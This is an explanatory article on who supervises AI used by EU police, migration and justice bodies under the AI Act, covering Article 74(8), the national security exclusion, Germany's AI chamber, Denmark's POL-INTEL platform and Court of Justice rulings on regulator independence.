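# Independent Oversight of AI Used by Police, Migration and Justice Authorities

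## Who supervises AI used by police, migration and justice bodies

Independent oversight of state AI means that a public body that takes no orders from the government examines the AI systems of police forces, border and asylum agencies, and courts. In the European Union, the rules for this oversight come from the AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, which entered into force on 1 August 2024, and from older law on personal data. Member states do most of the supervising, while one EU-level supervisor covers the EU's own institutions.

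Three examples show what supervisors may need to examine. In a face search, an investigator submits a picture of an unknown person, such as a still from a shop camera. Software compares the face with those in a police collection and lists candidates in order of similarity, and an officer decides whether one of them is the right person. Automated analysis of police databases joins records that a force normally keeps separate, such as case files, vehicle registrations and witness lists, and looks for links between people or for people who fit a pattern. Someone may appear in the results because they once reported a burglary. In risk assessment of asylum applicants, software attaches a score or warning to an application, for instance if it finds signs of a security risk, and the caseworker sees it before deciding how closely to examine the claim.

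People may never learn that an AI system produced a list, a link or a warning about them. Complaints will therefore reveal only some of the errors, and somebody else has to look for the rest.

### Data protection authorities and the law they apply

A data protection authority is an independent public body that enforces personal data law against companies and public bodies. It receives complaints, opens investigations on its own initiative, demands information and can order an organisation to change or stop what it does with data. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights and the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union both require this independence, and ordinary legislation cannot remove that requirement.

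Two laws govern most of the authority's oversight of a member state's public bodies. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies directly in every member state and covers most handling of personal data by public offices, usually including an asylum office's files on applicants. The Law Enforcement Directive, Directive (EU) 2016/680, covers the police, prosecutors and other competent authorities when they use personal data to prevent, investigate, detect or prosecute crimes or to carry out criminal penalties. Which law applies depends on why the data is used, so a police force's payroll falls under the GDPR and its face searches fall under the Directive. Because a directive works through national statutes, an authority's exact powers over the police vary from country to country. Neither law lets the authority supervise courts in their judicial work.

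Both laws bind whoever decides how and why to use personal data. The AI Act, unlike either of them, sets technical requirements that a software company must meet before it sells a face search product.

### Providers, deployers and market surveillance

The AI Act follows the pattern of EU product law and divides duties between two main roles. The provider develops an AI system, or has it developed, and supplies it or puts it into service under its own name. The deployer uses a system under its own authority. When a police force buys face search software, the company is the provider and the force is the deployer. A force that builds and uses its own software is both.

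Most duties apply to high-risk AI systems, meaning systems for uses that the Act lists as dangerous to health, safety or fundamental rights. The high-risk label requires the provider to manage risks, check its training data, document the system and test its accuracy. It requires the deployer to follow the instructions and put competent people in charge of oversight. It does not ban the system. The relevant list, Annex III, covers biometrics in point 1 (identifying people at a distance, categorising them by bodily features and recognising emotions), law enforcement in point 6, migration, asylum and border control in point 7, and the administration of justice and democratic processes in point 8. Face search falls under point 1 and the risk assessment of asylum applicants under point 7. Database analysis falls under point 6 if it profiles individuals, meaning that it automatically evaluates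 something about them. A plain search tool may fall outside the list.

Market surveillance is the EU's term for checking products that are already on sale or in use. Inspectors have long checked toys, lifts and electrical equipment this way, under general rules now set out in Regulation (EU) 2019/1020. The AI Act extends those rules to AI systems. National market surveillance authorities carry out the checks and can order corrections. They can inspect premises unannounced and take samples to reverse-engineer. According to the European Commission's *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act*, they can also impose penalties, and anyone with grounds to suspect an infringement can complain to them.

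The same face search raises two sets of questions. A data protection authority asks whether the police had a legal basis for searching this person's face, whether the search was necessary, and how long the result stays on file. A market surveillance authority asks whether the provider tested the software on suitable data, documented its error rates and designed it so that an officer can overrule it. In *Market Surveillance and Control of AI Systems in the Union Market*, the legal scholars Drechsler and Vogiatzoglou (2025) see a tension here, because product inspectors choose their powers according to the size of the risk, an approach unfamiliar to bodies whose job is to protect individual rights.

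### What Article 74(8) and (9) provide

Member states are fairly free to choose the market surveillance authorities for most AI systems. The law firm CMS counted some 2,000 of these authorities, including a Greek recycling agency, in *There are around 2,000 AI market surveillance authorities in the EU*. Article 74(8) narrows the choice for AI used in law enforcement, border management, or justice and democracy. It covers biometric systems under point 1 in so far as they are used for these purposes, and all high-risk systems under points 6, 7 and 8. According to the consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 74* page, member states can designate the data protection authority that is competent under the GDPR or the Law Enforcement Directive. They can instead designate any other authority under the conditions in Articles 41 to 44 of the Directive, which deal with the authority's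 independence, the appointment of its members and its establishment by law. Germany's model of an AI chamber at its Federal Network Agency uses the second option.

The European Commission's 2021 proposal was looser. According to a Council of the EU summary of the draft, a state could also have chosen the national body that already supervised its police, immigration or asylum authorities, so an inspectorate with close ties to the police might have qualified. Drechsler and Vogiatzoglou report that the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national data protection authorities, and the European Data Protection Supervisor both objected, and that Parliament and the Council each removed the option.

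Article 74(8) covers the systems in point 8 of Annex III, which include AI for influencing elections, so the authority that examines police software may also have to examine a private campaign firm. Under the same article, market surveillance may not affect judicial independence or interfere with judges acting in their judicial capacity. Benefit offices' high-risk systems are listed elsewhere in Annex III, and Article 74(8) does not require an independent regulator to supervise them, even though a wrong score can leave someone without income.

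A newer limit concerns systems built on general-purpose AI models, the kind of model behind chatbots. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act this summer, gives the AI Office, a part of the European Commission, exclusive competence where the same corporate group develops both the model and the system. If such a group sells a police force an analysis tool built on its own model, the AI Office supervises the company and the national authority supervises the force as deployer. The Commission is not part of the government whose police bought the tool, but it is not bound by Articles 41 to 44 of the Directive either. The amendment makes an exception for systems that police and border authorities provide themselves. This exception is clumsily drafted, because it applies only to systems that "fall under Article 74(6)", a paragraph about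 banks and other financial institutions. Read literally, it would cover no police system. A separate, clearer clause exempts justice systems under point 8.

If a member state picks a body other than its data protection authority, the data protection authority keeps its powers under the GDPR and the Directive. It can still investigate the face search as a use of personal data. If it needs documents that exist because of the AI Act to fulfil its own mandate, it can request them from the market surveillance authority, which must grant access without undue delay. Two regulators may then examine the same police system, each holding part of the documentation.

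Article 74(9) makes the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) the market surveillance authority for the EU's own institutions, bodies, offices and agencies, including Europol, the police agency, and Frontex, the border agency. The EDPS already enforces data protection law against them. Its remit is wider than that of its national counterparts because it covers every kind of AI system within the Act's scope, except when the Court of Justice is acting in its judicial capacity. The EDPS can also fine the institutions it supervises. Its *High-Risk AI Systems Mapping Report in European Institutions, Agencies and Bodies* (2025) contains a preliminary map of systems that may turn out to be high-risk.

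The EDPS is also the notified body for certain high-risk systems, so it assesses them before they are used (EDPS, *Towards trustworthy AI in the EU public administration*, 2026). National authorities under Article 74(8) likewise act as both supervisor and assessor when a biometric system for police, immigration or asylum authorities needs an outside assessment. An authority may therefore later have to find fault with a system it approved. The EDPS's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) describes a separation between AI Act work and data protection work, which addresses a different problem.

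### Why the legislator turned to rights regulators

Drechsler and Vogiatzoglou explain that data protection authorities were chosen because they have dealt with AI's risks to fundamental rights for longer than product inspectors have. The authorities made their own case in *Statement 3/2024 on data protection authorities’ role in the Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024), which the European Data Protection Board (EDPB) adopted four days after the Act's publication. They pointed to their guidelines, investigations and sanctions in AI cases, their skill in judging risks to rights, and their full independence. They also argued that a single contact point would help everyone who has to comply with both the AI Act and data protection law, since most high-risk systems handle personal data.

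The Board recommended that every member state choose its data protection authority for the uses in Article 74(8), and consider it for the remaining uses in Annex III. The recommendation comes from the bodies that would gain the role. The French authority, the CNIL, was open about this in CNIL's *AI Act* (2024), whose full headline is "Data Protection Authorities want to be in charge of high-risk systems". Despite that interest, their independence is a strong argument for choosing them where the regulator has to examine the police on behalf of the public. Their expertise is a weaker argument, because someone can know whether a face search was lawful without knowing how to measure the software's error rate.

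The supervisory authorities are also short of money and staff, which the EDPB acknowledged when it asked member states to provide more of both. Drechsler and Vogiatzoglou say more bluntly that the authorities already struggle with their caseload and have so far done little to enforce the Law Enforcement Directive, the law under which they are supposed to supervise the police.

### The timetable

The AI Act applies in stages, and the amending regulation of July 2026 moved some of them. These dates matter for police, migration and justice bodies:

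| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Prohibited practices |
| 2 August 2025 | Governance rules; deadline for member states to name their authorities |
| 2 August 2026 | General date of application, including market surveillance |
| 2 December 2027 | Requirements and obligations for high-risk uses in Annex III |
| 2 August 2030 | Compliance deadline for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities |
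| 31 December 2030 | Compliance deadline for older AI components of the EU's large-scale IT systems |

The prohibitions already bind the police. They forbid, for example, predicting solely from profiling that someone will commit a crime, and building face databases by indiscriminately scraping images from the internet. They also forbid live face recognition in public places for law enforcement, with narrow exceptions. A market surveillance authority can enforce these bans now.

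Obligations for the uses in Annex III were due on 2 August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council postponed them by sixteen months because technical standards were late and member states had been slow to set up their authorities. *Who Oversees AI in the EU?*, a survey of national plans, found most member states behind schedule one week before the August 2025 deadline for naming authorities. Parliament approved the postponement by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions (European Parliament, *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*, 2026).

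Older systems have longer to comply. Under the amended Article 111(2), the Act applies to a high-risk system that was on the market or in service before 2 December 2027 only if its design changes significantly after that date. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design does not change. The recitals, the explanatory part of the regulation, add that the decisive date is when the first unit of a given type and model came onto the market. A police force could therefore buy a face search product in 2029 that its maker first sold in 2026 and, if the design had not changed, use it for more than a year before the requirements applied. Article 111(1), which Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* reproduces in its consolidated form, sets a deadline of the end of 2030 for AI components of the large-scale IT systems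 in Annex X that were in service before 2 August 2027. These systems include the Visa Information System and Eurodac, the database of asylum seekers' fingerprints. Until these deadlines, regulators questioning such a system must rely mainly on the GDPR, the Law Enforcement Directive and the data protection regulation for EU institutions.

### Intelligence oversight bodies

Some countries have intelligence oversight bodies, which check whether intelligence services obey the law and have long experience of secret state systems. The Dutch Review Committee on the Intelligence and Security Services is one example. A data protection authority supervises almost everyone who handles personal data, including hospitals, online shops and the police, while an intelligence oversight body supervises a handful of services and usually knows them well. Its staff normally hold security clearance, which is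 official permission to see classified information, and it may publish one version of a report while keeping another secret. It oversees a service's whole operation, whether or not personal data are the main issue. In some countries it must also examine a surveillance measure before the service may use it, whereas a data protection authority mostly becomes involved afterwards. The AI Act gives intelligence oversight bodies no role of their own, since it excludes systems used exclusively for national security.

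## Which state AI systems the regulator may examine

The exclusion of national security is one of several limits on a supervisor's remit, or legal competence, which covers the systems, organisations and questions that the law entrusts to it. Access is the supervisor's actual ability to open the documentation, run the software and read the logs. The European Commission's *Article 75* page, which reproduces the amended AI Act, contains a rule for an authority that has remit but no access. If a market surveillance authority cannot finish investigating a high-risk system because it has failed to obtain information about the underlying general-purpose model, it can turn to the AI Office, which must supply within 30 days any information it considers relevant.

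A regulator that is refused access to an AI system within its remit can insist and, if necessary, impose penalties, but it may not examine a system outside its remit, even if the police are willing to show it.

### National security, defence and military uses

Article 2(3) of the AI Act leaves the member states' powers over national security untouched. It also excludes AI systems from the Act in so far as they serve "exclusively" military, defence or national security purposes, as the marked-up text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows. The exclusion depends on the system's purpose, whatever type of organisation uses it, and *Recital 24* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) repeats this point. The Act therefore does not cover police software used only for counter-espionage, but it does cover an intelligence service's software when used in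 an ordinary fraud investigation.

The same recital covers systems with mixed uses. If a provider supplies software for both law enforcement and national security, the provider has to comply with the Act, although the Act does not cover the intelligence service's own use of the software. If the police borrow a system built for the army, the Act covers the police use.

The Act defines law enforcement to include preventing threats to public security, but it does not define national security. A planned bomb attack threatens both public and national security, so the same search can count as either law enforcement or national security depending on who describes it. The police force or service classifies it first, and a regulator who doubts the classification has to challenge it from outside the organisation.

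*The AI Act National Security Exception*, an analysis on the constitutional law forum Verfassungsblog, traces the exclusion to the last stage of the negotiations. According to its abstract, the exclusion contravenes earlier EU case law. In *Privacy International* (2020), for instance, the Court of Justice applied EU privacy law to a British scheme that made telecoms companies hand customers' data to the intelligence agencies. EU law governed what the companies had to do, even though the purpose was national security. The AI Act, by contrast, releases a company from its duties if it sells a system solely for national security purposes. Defenders of the exclusion can point to Article 4(2) of the EU Treaty, which makes national security the sole responsibility of each member state. Statewatch's *Automating Authority*, a critical report by a civil liberties group on AI in policing and border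 control, predicts substantial litigation over the Act, with this exclusion among the likely subjects. Until a court rules, a regulator should assume that the exclusion holds. Data protection law is of little help, because the Law Enforcement Directive does not apply outside the scope of EU law either. Oversight therefore depends on national law and, where a country has one, its intelligence oversight body.

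Two smaller exclusions matter to police forces. The Act does not cover research and testing before a system reaches the market or enters service, unless the testing takes place in real-world conditions. The market surveillance authority can therefore examine a pilot on live cases but not a laboratory trial on archived footage. The Act also excludes foreign public authorities and international organisations that use AI while cooperating with EU police and courts, provided that they offer adequate safeguards. If such an authority runs a face search for an EU force and sends back a name, the European regulator cannot examine the software it used.

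### Courts acting in their judicial capacity

The AI Act bars the authority from interfering with judges' judicial work, but it does not exempt the AI systems judges use. Annex III expressly lists as high-risk AI that helps judges research facts and law and apply the law to a case. The authority may not ask a judge why she followed a system's suggestion, but it may presumably test the product and question the company that sells it.

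Data protection authorities cannot supervise judicial work, and the Court of Justice has read that limit broadly. In 2022 it held that a Dutch court was acting in its judicial capacity when it gave journalists temporary access to case documents, so the Dutch data protection authority could not examine the matter. If judges apply this reading to the AI Act, it could also prevent regulators from examining software that courts use for tasks related to a decision, such as preparing files for the press.

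The Law Enforcement Directive allows member states to extend its exemption for courts to other independent judicial authorities, and its recitals give public prosecutors as an example. A data protection authority might therefore be able to examine a prosecutor's link-analysis tool in one country but not in another. It is untested whether the AI Act's rule on judicial authorities protects prosecutors in the same way.

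### Systems that the provider declares not to be high-risk

A system on the Annex III list is not always high-risk. Under the rules on the European Commission's *Article 6* page, a provider may conclude that its listed system poses no significant risk of harm to people's health, safety or rights, if one of four conditions applies:

- The system performs a narrow procedural task, such as sorting incoming documents by type.
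- It improves the result of something a person has already done, such as the wording of a finished report.
- It detects patterns in past decisions, or deviations from them, without replacing or influencing the human assessment unless someone properly reviews the result.
- It does preparatory work for an assessment, such as translating an asylum file.

The one exception is that a listed system that profiles people is always high-risk, so a tool that ranks burglary suspects cannot be exempted as "preparatory".

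Nobody approves this conclusion in advance. The provider documents its reasoning, registers the system and gives the documentation to a national authority on request. A police force that builds its own tool therefore classifies it too. Statewatch counts this self-assessment among the Act's loopholes. The criticism is only partly fair, since Article 80 allows a market surveillance authority to evaluate a system that it believes a provider has misclassified, order corrections, and fine the provider if it did so to avoid the rules, but the authority can only do this if it notices the system.

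In July 2026 the European Parliament and Council deleted the short summary of the provider's reasons and the list of member states where the system is available from the registration form for AI systems that providers have assessed as not high-risk. They wanted to make registration more proportionate, and they kept the duty to document the assessment. A regulator browsing the register can still see which of the four conditions a provider relied on, but has to ask for the explanation, so mistaken assessments are a little harder to notice.

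The declaration may also change who supervises the system, because Article 74(8) requires an independent authority only for high-risk systems. A member state may leave any other system to an ordinary product regulator that takes instructions from a ministry. A wrong declaration could therefore move a police tool away from the one body meant by law to examine the police.

Much depends on how strictly authorities read the four conditions. The European Commission had to publish guidelines by 2 February 2026, but its *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) were still out for comment in May. According to the law firm Gowling WLG's *Commission publishes draft guidelines on identifying high-risk AI systems under Article 6*, the draft keeps the exception narrow and treats interconnected systems as one. A supplier could not avoid the rules by selling a harmless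 search module and a scoring module separately if the two work together.

### The closed part of the EU register

Providers must register high-risk systems in an EU database, most of which is public. Article 49(4) places police, migration and border systems under points 1, 6 and 7 of Annex III in a non-public section. Only the Commission and the authorities named under Article 74(8) can access this section, and it contains no description of the systems' data and operating logic. Systems for the administration of justice are registered in the public part.

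Registering these systems in a non-public section of the EU database does not change the regulator's remit, but it leaves fewer people who could tell the regulator where to look. A journalist, defence lawyer or researcher cannot check whether the local police have registered their software. If a country has given the Article 74(8) role to another body, its data protection authority cannot open the section either and has to request what it needs. Police forces wanted this secrecy. In a document obtained by Statewatch, the European Clearing Board, an informal group set up by senior police officers, took credit for "important changes" in the Council's position on the AI Act. These included an exception from the duty to publish the AI systems that police forces use or develop.

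### Older systems

Until the 2030 deadline, the regulator can still examine older systems for prohibited practices, because the transitional rule does not postpone the bans. It can also argue that a significant design change has ended the grace period, but this is difficult to prove. For example, if a supplier replaces the matching model in a face search product but keeps the name and screens, the police force may see only a routine update, although the supplier knows what changed.

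Under the wording in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 111*, the AI Act's bans still apply to the AI components of the EU's large migration and police databases, and the regular evaluations of each database must take the Act's requirements into account. Statewatch therefore overstates the exemption when it describes it as total until 2030.

### Systems built on general-purpose models

The AI Office has exclusive competence over companies that build systems on their own general-purpose models. This competence covers a deployer only if the deployer is the provider or belongs to the same group. All other deployers remain under national supervision.

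A police force may buy a commercial chat assistant from the company that also trained the underlying model. The AI Office supervises that company. If officers use the assistant to tidy up emails, the use is not high-risk, and the national market surveillance authority can enforce little against the force beyond the general rules. Asking it how reliable a witness statement is, however, falls under point 6 of Annex III. Under Article 25, an organisation that repurposes an ordinary AI system for a high-risk use takes on the provider's duties, so the force would have to manage risks, test accuracy and produce technical documentation for software it did not write. The national authority would probably supervise the force in that role, since the force does not belong to the company's group. But the company still developed the software, and the amended Article 75 does not settle whether the AI Office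 keeps some jurisdiction.

A national authority that suspects the company itself can send the AI Office a reasoned request, and the AI Office has four months to state whether it will act. If an AI Office investigation involves access to a public authority's data or system, the national authority must assist. The national authority can still act against the force in the meantime.

The exception for law enforcement does not change this division, because even if a court corrects its faulty cross-reference, the exception covers only systems "provided by" police and border authorities. An example is a system that a police force has developed on its own model, which is rare. Either way, the AI Office supervises tools that companies sell to the police. The exception for the administration of justice is wider because it depends on how a system is used, not on who sells it. If one company sells a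 similar assistant to the police and to a court, the AI Office supervises the police product and the national authority supervises the court product. The EDPS remains responsible when an EU agency such as Europol is the user.

### How German law divides the remit

A member state can also divide the remit among its own authorities, as Germany did in the *Gesetz zur Durchführung der Verordnung über künstliche Intelligenz* (2026). The act makes an independent AI chamber at the Federal Network Agency responsible for high-risk systems in law enforcement, migration, justice and democracy. But if a public body of one of the Länder (federal states) provides or uses an AI system, the authority named in that state's law is responsible for market surveillance.

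The Länder run most of Germany's police forces, public prosecutors' offices and courts, so the exception for them leaves the federal chamber mainly with federal bodies such as the Federal Police, the Federal Criminal Police Office and the asylum office. The Länder may create sixteen different supervisors through their own laws. Each must meet the EU's conditions of independence, although the federal act does not repeat those conditions for the Länder. It is also unclear who examines a company that sells the same analysis tool to a state force and to the Federal Police. To limit the confusion, the act lets anyone complain to the Federal Network Agency, which forwards the complaint to the competent authority and tells the complainant which one it is.

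Under a second provision, the chamber may not check whether the legal conditions for ordering remote biometric identification were met, or review the use of such a system in an individual case. If the Federal Police compare a still from a station camera with their photo collection, for example, the chamber may examine whether the software's documented error rates are sound. Whether the search was permissible for that offence is decided by the judge or independent administrative body that authorises the use, and by the data protection authority within its own powers.

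The reason for this is that a regulator that reviewed the orders would in effect be reviewing judges. But under Article 26(10) of the AI Act, police forces must report every year to the market surveillance authority on their use of retrospective face search, and must show it the records of individual uses on request. In Germany the chamber would therefore receive evidence of individual searches but would not be allowed to judge them. Nobody has yet tested in court whether a national law may narrow the regulator's task in this way.

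If the Federal Network Agency suspects a federal revenue authority, such as customs, of breaking the AI Act with a system for administering taxes or duties, it needs the Finance Ministry's agreement to use its enforcement powers. It can set the ministry a deadline, but if the two have not agreed by then, the case passes to the ministry, which is the suspected authority's superior. The regulator can therefore lose a case within its remit when it tries to enforce the Act. EU law leaves more room for this arrangement because tax administration is not among the uses in Article 74(8).

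### National choices in seven countries

No EU-wide public list shows who supervises police, migration and justice AI in each member state. The closest substitute is the European Commission's list of single points of contact, the authorities that deal with the public and other member states on their country's AI supervision. The middle column shows that list as of April 2026.

| Country | Point of contact listed | Position on police, migration and justice AI |
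|---|---|---|
| Germany | None | Since July 2026, the AI chamber for federal bodies and state-law authorities for the Länder |
| France | None | Not shown in the list |
| Netherlands | None | Not shown in the list |
| Ireland | Minister for Enterprise, Tourism and Employment | Not shown in the list |
| Italy | National Cybersecurity Agency | Not shown in the list |
| Spain | Agency for the Supervision of AI, final decision pending | Not shown in the list |
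| Denmark | None | In August 2026, the ministry was still working on naming supervisors |

A country with an empty entry may still have chosen an authority, and a named contact may not be the body that examines the police. Ireland's contact is a minister, who could hardly do that job because Article 74(8) requires the supervisor to be independent of the government. The Commission can open infringement proceedings against member states that missed the August 2025 deadline for naming their authorities.

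A Danish bill on supervision lapsed when the country held an election in March, according to B.T.'s *EU-regler for kunstig intelligens gælder men dansk klagevej mangler* (2026), a newspaper report from 6 August. The ministry planned to reintroduce the bill in the next parliamentary year. Johan Busse, who chairs the Danish Data Ethics Council, objected that the new transparency rules already applied but citizens had no real way to complain about a breach.

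Denmark also has a treaty opt-out from EU police and criminal justice cooperation. Under recital 41 of the AI Act, the ban on live face recognition by the police and the special rules on retrospective searches do not bind Denmark in that field. Ireland has a more limited exemption under recital 40. The law that a regulator applies in either country may therefore require less of the police than the Act does in Germany.

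### One platform, two users

The Danish police system POL-INTEL is another case on which these limits can be tested. The police introduced it in 2017 and 2018. It is an analysis platform from the American company Palantir that joins data from separate police systems. The Danish justice ministry (Justitsministeriet) described it in a 2021 answer to a parliamentary committee, *Besvarelse af spørgsmål nr. 908 (Alm. del) fra Folketingets Retsudvalg*. About 11,000 people could use its search function, which gathers what the police hold on a person, address or vehicle. Another function, open to about 800 trained staff, draws maps, timelines and networks of contacts. The police log every user's activity.

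In April 2025 the justice minister introduced a bill on the domestic intelligence service, PET (Justitsministeriet, *Forslag til Lov om ændring af lov om Politiets Efterretningstjeneste (PET)*, 2025). The bill would allow other public authorities to give PET a direct electronic connection to their registers and systems. If PET obtained such a connection to a police platform like POL-INTEL, it might use the platform to look for spies while detectives used it to look for burglars.

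The data protection authority can examine the detectives' searches under the national law that implements the Directive. The market surveillance authority can examine the platform if it is a high-risk AI system, which it would be if it profiled people. Since the police brought the platform into service long before December 2027, they would have until August 2030 to meet the requirements, unless its design changes significantly. The AI Act still covers the platform even though an intelligence service also uses it, because it is not used exclusively for national security.

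PET's searches fall outside the AI Act and the Directive. The Danish intelligence oversight body, Tilsynet med Efterretningstjenesterne, examines them. The bill would require PET to notify this body of every direct connection that PET sets up, uses, changes or closes. It would also let the body follow the connection into the other authority's system, as far as necessary to check what PET did there. Oversight of a shared platform requires this access across institutions.

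The data protection authority can examine whether the police were allowed to pass a record to PET, but not how PET handles it in its own systems. Under the bill, PET could keep large datasets without assessing the relevance of each item, normally for up to five years and at most for twenty, and analyse them to find new targets. The people concerned would be unlikely to find out, because when an authority passes data to PET, the bill would suspend, among other things, their GDPR right to learn who has received their data.

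An earlier bill in the Folketinget, the Danish parliament, provided for the data protection authority's secretariat to also serve the intelligence oversight body, through a separate unit that answers to that body on professional matters. Sharing a secretariat could make it easier to notice that both regulators are looking at the same platform, but it does not merge their powers.

Some gaps in oversight would remain. The AI Act's accuracy requirements do not apply to PET's use, so the oversight body could find a search lawful without anyone having measured how often the tool links the wrong people in espionage cases. If PET installed its own copy of the software solely for national security, the Act would not apply to that copy, even if it were identical to the one the market surveillance authority had tested. No body has a clear remit for information that passes from PET back to the police.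 If a PET analyst marks a person as suspicious and the mark later moves that person up a detective's list, the police regulator can examine the list but not the reason for the mark. The oversight body can examine the reason but not what the detective does with the mark, because that is police work.

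## Independence from government

The government that runs the police and the asylum office also appoints and pays the people who supervise them. If a regulator finds that officers searched a face database unlawfully, its report embarrasses the ministers who propose the regulator's budget. This is why Article 74(8) of the AI Act refers to Articles 41 to 44 of the Law Enforcement Directive, which set the standard that EU law calls complete independence.

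### What Articles 41 to 44 require

Article 41 requires each member state to have one or more independent public authorities, and Article 42 contains the core of the standard. The authority's members, meaning the person or panel at its head, may not seek or take instructions from anybody and must remain free from direct and indirect external influence. An interior minister who orders the authority to close a case is exerting direct influence. Influence is indirect when, for example, an official softens a report because she knows that the ministry will decide on her next promotion.

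The other conditions cover the points at which a government could apply pressure:

| Point | Condition | Article |
|---|---|---|
| Appointment | Parliament, government, head of state or an independent body appoints the members in a transparent procedure | 43(1) |
| Qualifications | Members need relevant experience and skills, particularly in data protection, and the law sets the requirements | 43(2), 44(1) |
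| Term | At least four years; the law determines whether reappointment is possible | 44(1) |
| Removal | Only for serious misconduct, or if a member no longer meets the conditions for the office | 43(4) |
| Staff | The authority chooses its own staff, who answer only to its members | 42(5) |
| Money | Sufficient resources and a separate, public annual budget | 42(4), 42(6) |

These conditions leave the government some influence. It may itself appoint the head of the authority and decline to reappoint her when her term ends. It may also propose a smaller budget, as long as the authority can still do its work. But it may not dismiss her during her term over a critical report on the police.

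Independence is about who can put pressure on a regulator, and impartiality about the regulator's own relation to the case, such as whether it has a stake in the outcome. An inspector in an interior ministry may judge a face search product fairly and still lack independence, because the minister can overrule her. Even a regulator that no minister can overrule may be partial if it has to judge software it approved.

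The AI Act sets a weaker standard for ordinary market surveillance authorities, such as those that check recruitment software. Article 70 requires them to exercise their powers "independently, impartially and without bias", the same wording used in the EU's general rules on product inspection. Article 70 does not require a minimum term, protection from removal or a separate budget.

It is disputed how much the wording alone requires. The legal scholars Martini and Botta (2024), in *Nationale KI-Aufsicht*, a study for the Bertelsmann Stiftung, read the AI Act as ruling out all three kinds of supervision that German ministries exercise over subordinate bodies: review of both the lawfulness and the merits of decisions, review of their lawfulness only, and review of how staff perform their duties. The German government evidently reads Article 70 more loosely. The Bundesregierung's *Entwurf eines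 Gesetzes zur Durchführung der Verordnung (EU) 2024/1689* (2026), the bill to implement the AI Act sent to parliament in March, includes plans for new AI posts at the Federal Network Agency in an area where the digital ministry reviews both the lawfulness and the merits of decisions.

### Three rulings of the Court of Justice

The EU's first data protection directive, from 1995, required data protection authorities to act "with complete independence" but did not define the term. The Court of Justice defined it in three cases that the European Commission brought against member states.

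*Commission v Germany* (C-518/07), decided in 2010, concerned the authorities that supervised private companies in the German Länder. These authorities were under state scrutiny, so the government of a Land, or a body under it, could influence their decisions or cancel and replace those decisions. Germany argued that the authorities only had to be independent of the companies they supervised. It considered state scrutiny an internal matter of the administration that served to keep the authorities within the law.

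The Court disagreed and read "complete" as excluding any outside influence, including the government's. It reasoned that a Land government could have its own interest in how a company handles data. The government might be the company's partner or customer, want access to its database for tax or police purposes, or want to protect a local employer. The Commission did not have to prove that any government had interfered. The risk of political influence was enough, because an authority might adapt its decisions in advance to what its superiors would like, which the Court called "prior compliance".

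Germany also argued that independence was undemocratic because ministers cannot answer to parliament for an authority they cannot direct. The Court replied that public bodies may exist outside the ministerial hierarchy as long as they are bound by law and the courts can review their decisions. Parliament or the government can appoint their heads, and the law can require the bodies to report to parliament. The case was about oversight of companies, but the argument for independence applies more strongly to oversight of the police. If a government's possible interest in a company's database is enough to disqualify it from directing the authority, its interest in its own police records should be too.

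*Commission v Austria* (C-614/10) followed in 2012. Austrian law already prohibited anyone from giving instructions to the members of the country's Data Protection Commission, and Austria considered this sufficient. The Court held that a ban on instructions was necessary but not enough, and objected to three features of the commission:

- Its managing member was a federal official whose superior supervised and assessed her or him, which could again lead to prior compliance.
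- Its office was part of the Federal Chancellery, and the staff were Chancellery officials. The commission had to supervise the Chancellery as well.
- The Federal Chancellor had an unconditional right to information about all aspects of its work.

The Court did not require the commission to have its own budget heading. It allowed member states to place an authority under a ministry for budgetary purposes, as long as the allocation of staff and equipment did not compromise its independence. The Law Enforcement Directive of 2016 is stricter and requires a separate, public annual budget.

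*Commission v Hungary* (C-288/12) concerned whether a government can remove a supervisor by abolishing the office. Hungary's data protection commissioner, András Jóri, began a six-year term in September 2008. When a new constitution took effect at the start of 2012, Hungary replaced his office with a new authority under a different head, ending his term almost three years early.

The Court accepted that a member state may reorganise its supervision, but held that the state must let the person in office serve the full term, if necessary through transitional rules. If a state could end a term whenever it reorganised supervision, the threat of early removal would be enough to make a supervisor compliant. The ruling came in April 2014, five months before Jóri's term would have expired anyway. The Court can declare such a removal unlawful, but its ruling may come too late to help the supervisor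 much.

### How the German AI chamber is built

Germany is a good test of these conditions because it placed its AI chamber within an existing regulator rather than in a data protection authority or an entirely new body. That regulator is the Federal Network Agency, which oversees energy, telecommunications, post and railways. The implementing act, published in the Bundesgesetzblatt in July 2026, makes the agency's president the chamber's chair and the two vice-presidents its other members. The three decide by simple majority, and the chair breaks ties.

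The chamber has its own office but uses the agency's staff and equipment. Employees answer only to the chamber's three members when they work for it. The act prohibits the chamber from seeking or taking instructions and repeats the Directive's wording on direct and indirect influence. The chamber must send a report on its activities to the Bundestag, the federal parliament, by 31 March each year, starting with the report for 2026.

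The Bundesregierung says it modelled the chamber on the agency's existing ruling chambers, which decide regulatory cases in panels. It considered making the whole agency or one department independent, but found a chamber the best compromise between the legal requirements and what was practical. The chamber runs the whole procedure and can open cases on its own initiative. The government justified the annual report by saying that a body that takes no instructions needs some democratic control. The Court expressly accepted reports to parliament in the German case of 2010, and they differ from the Austrian Chancellor's right to demand any information at any time.

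### The case against the chamber

Several experts argue that the chamber breaches Article 74(8). The argument has five steps:

1. Article 74(8) gives member states two options, a data protection authority or another authority that meets the conditions in Articles 41 to 44 of the Directive.
2. The chamber is not a data protection authority, so it has to meet these conditions. A ban on instructions is not enough, as the Court held in the Austrian case.
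3. The conditions include separate staff, a separate public budget, and members whose qualifications are set by law.
4. The chamber is a committee inside an agency. It borrows the agency's staff, has no budget, and its members need no particular qualifications for AI or data protection.
5. Germany has therefore not designated a supervisor that Article 74(8) allows.

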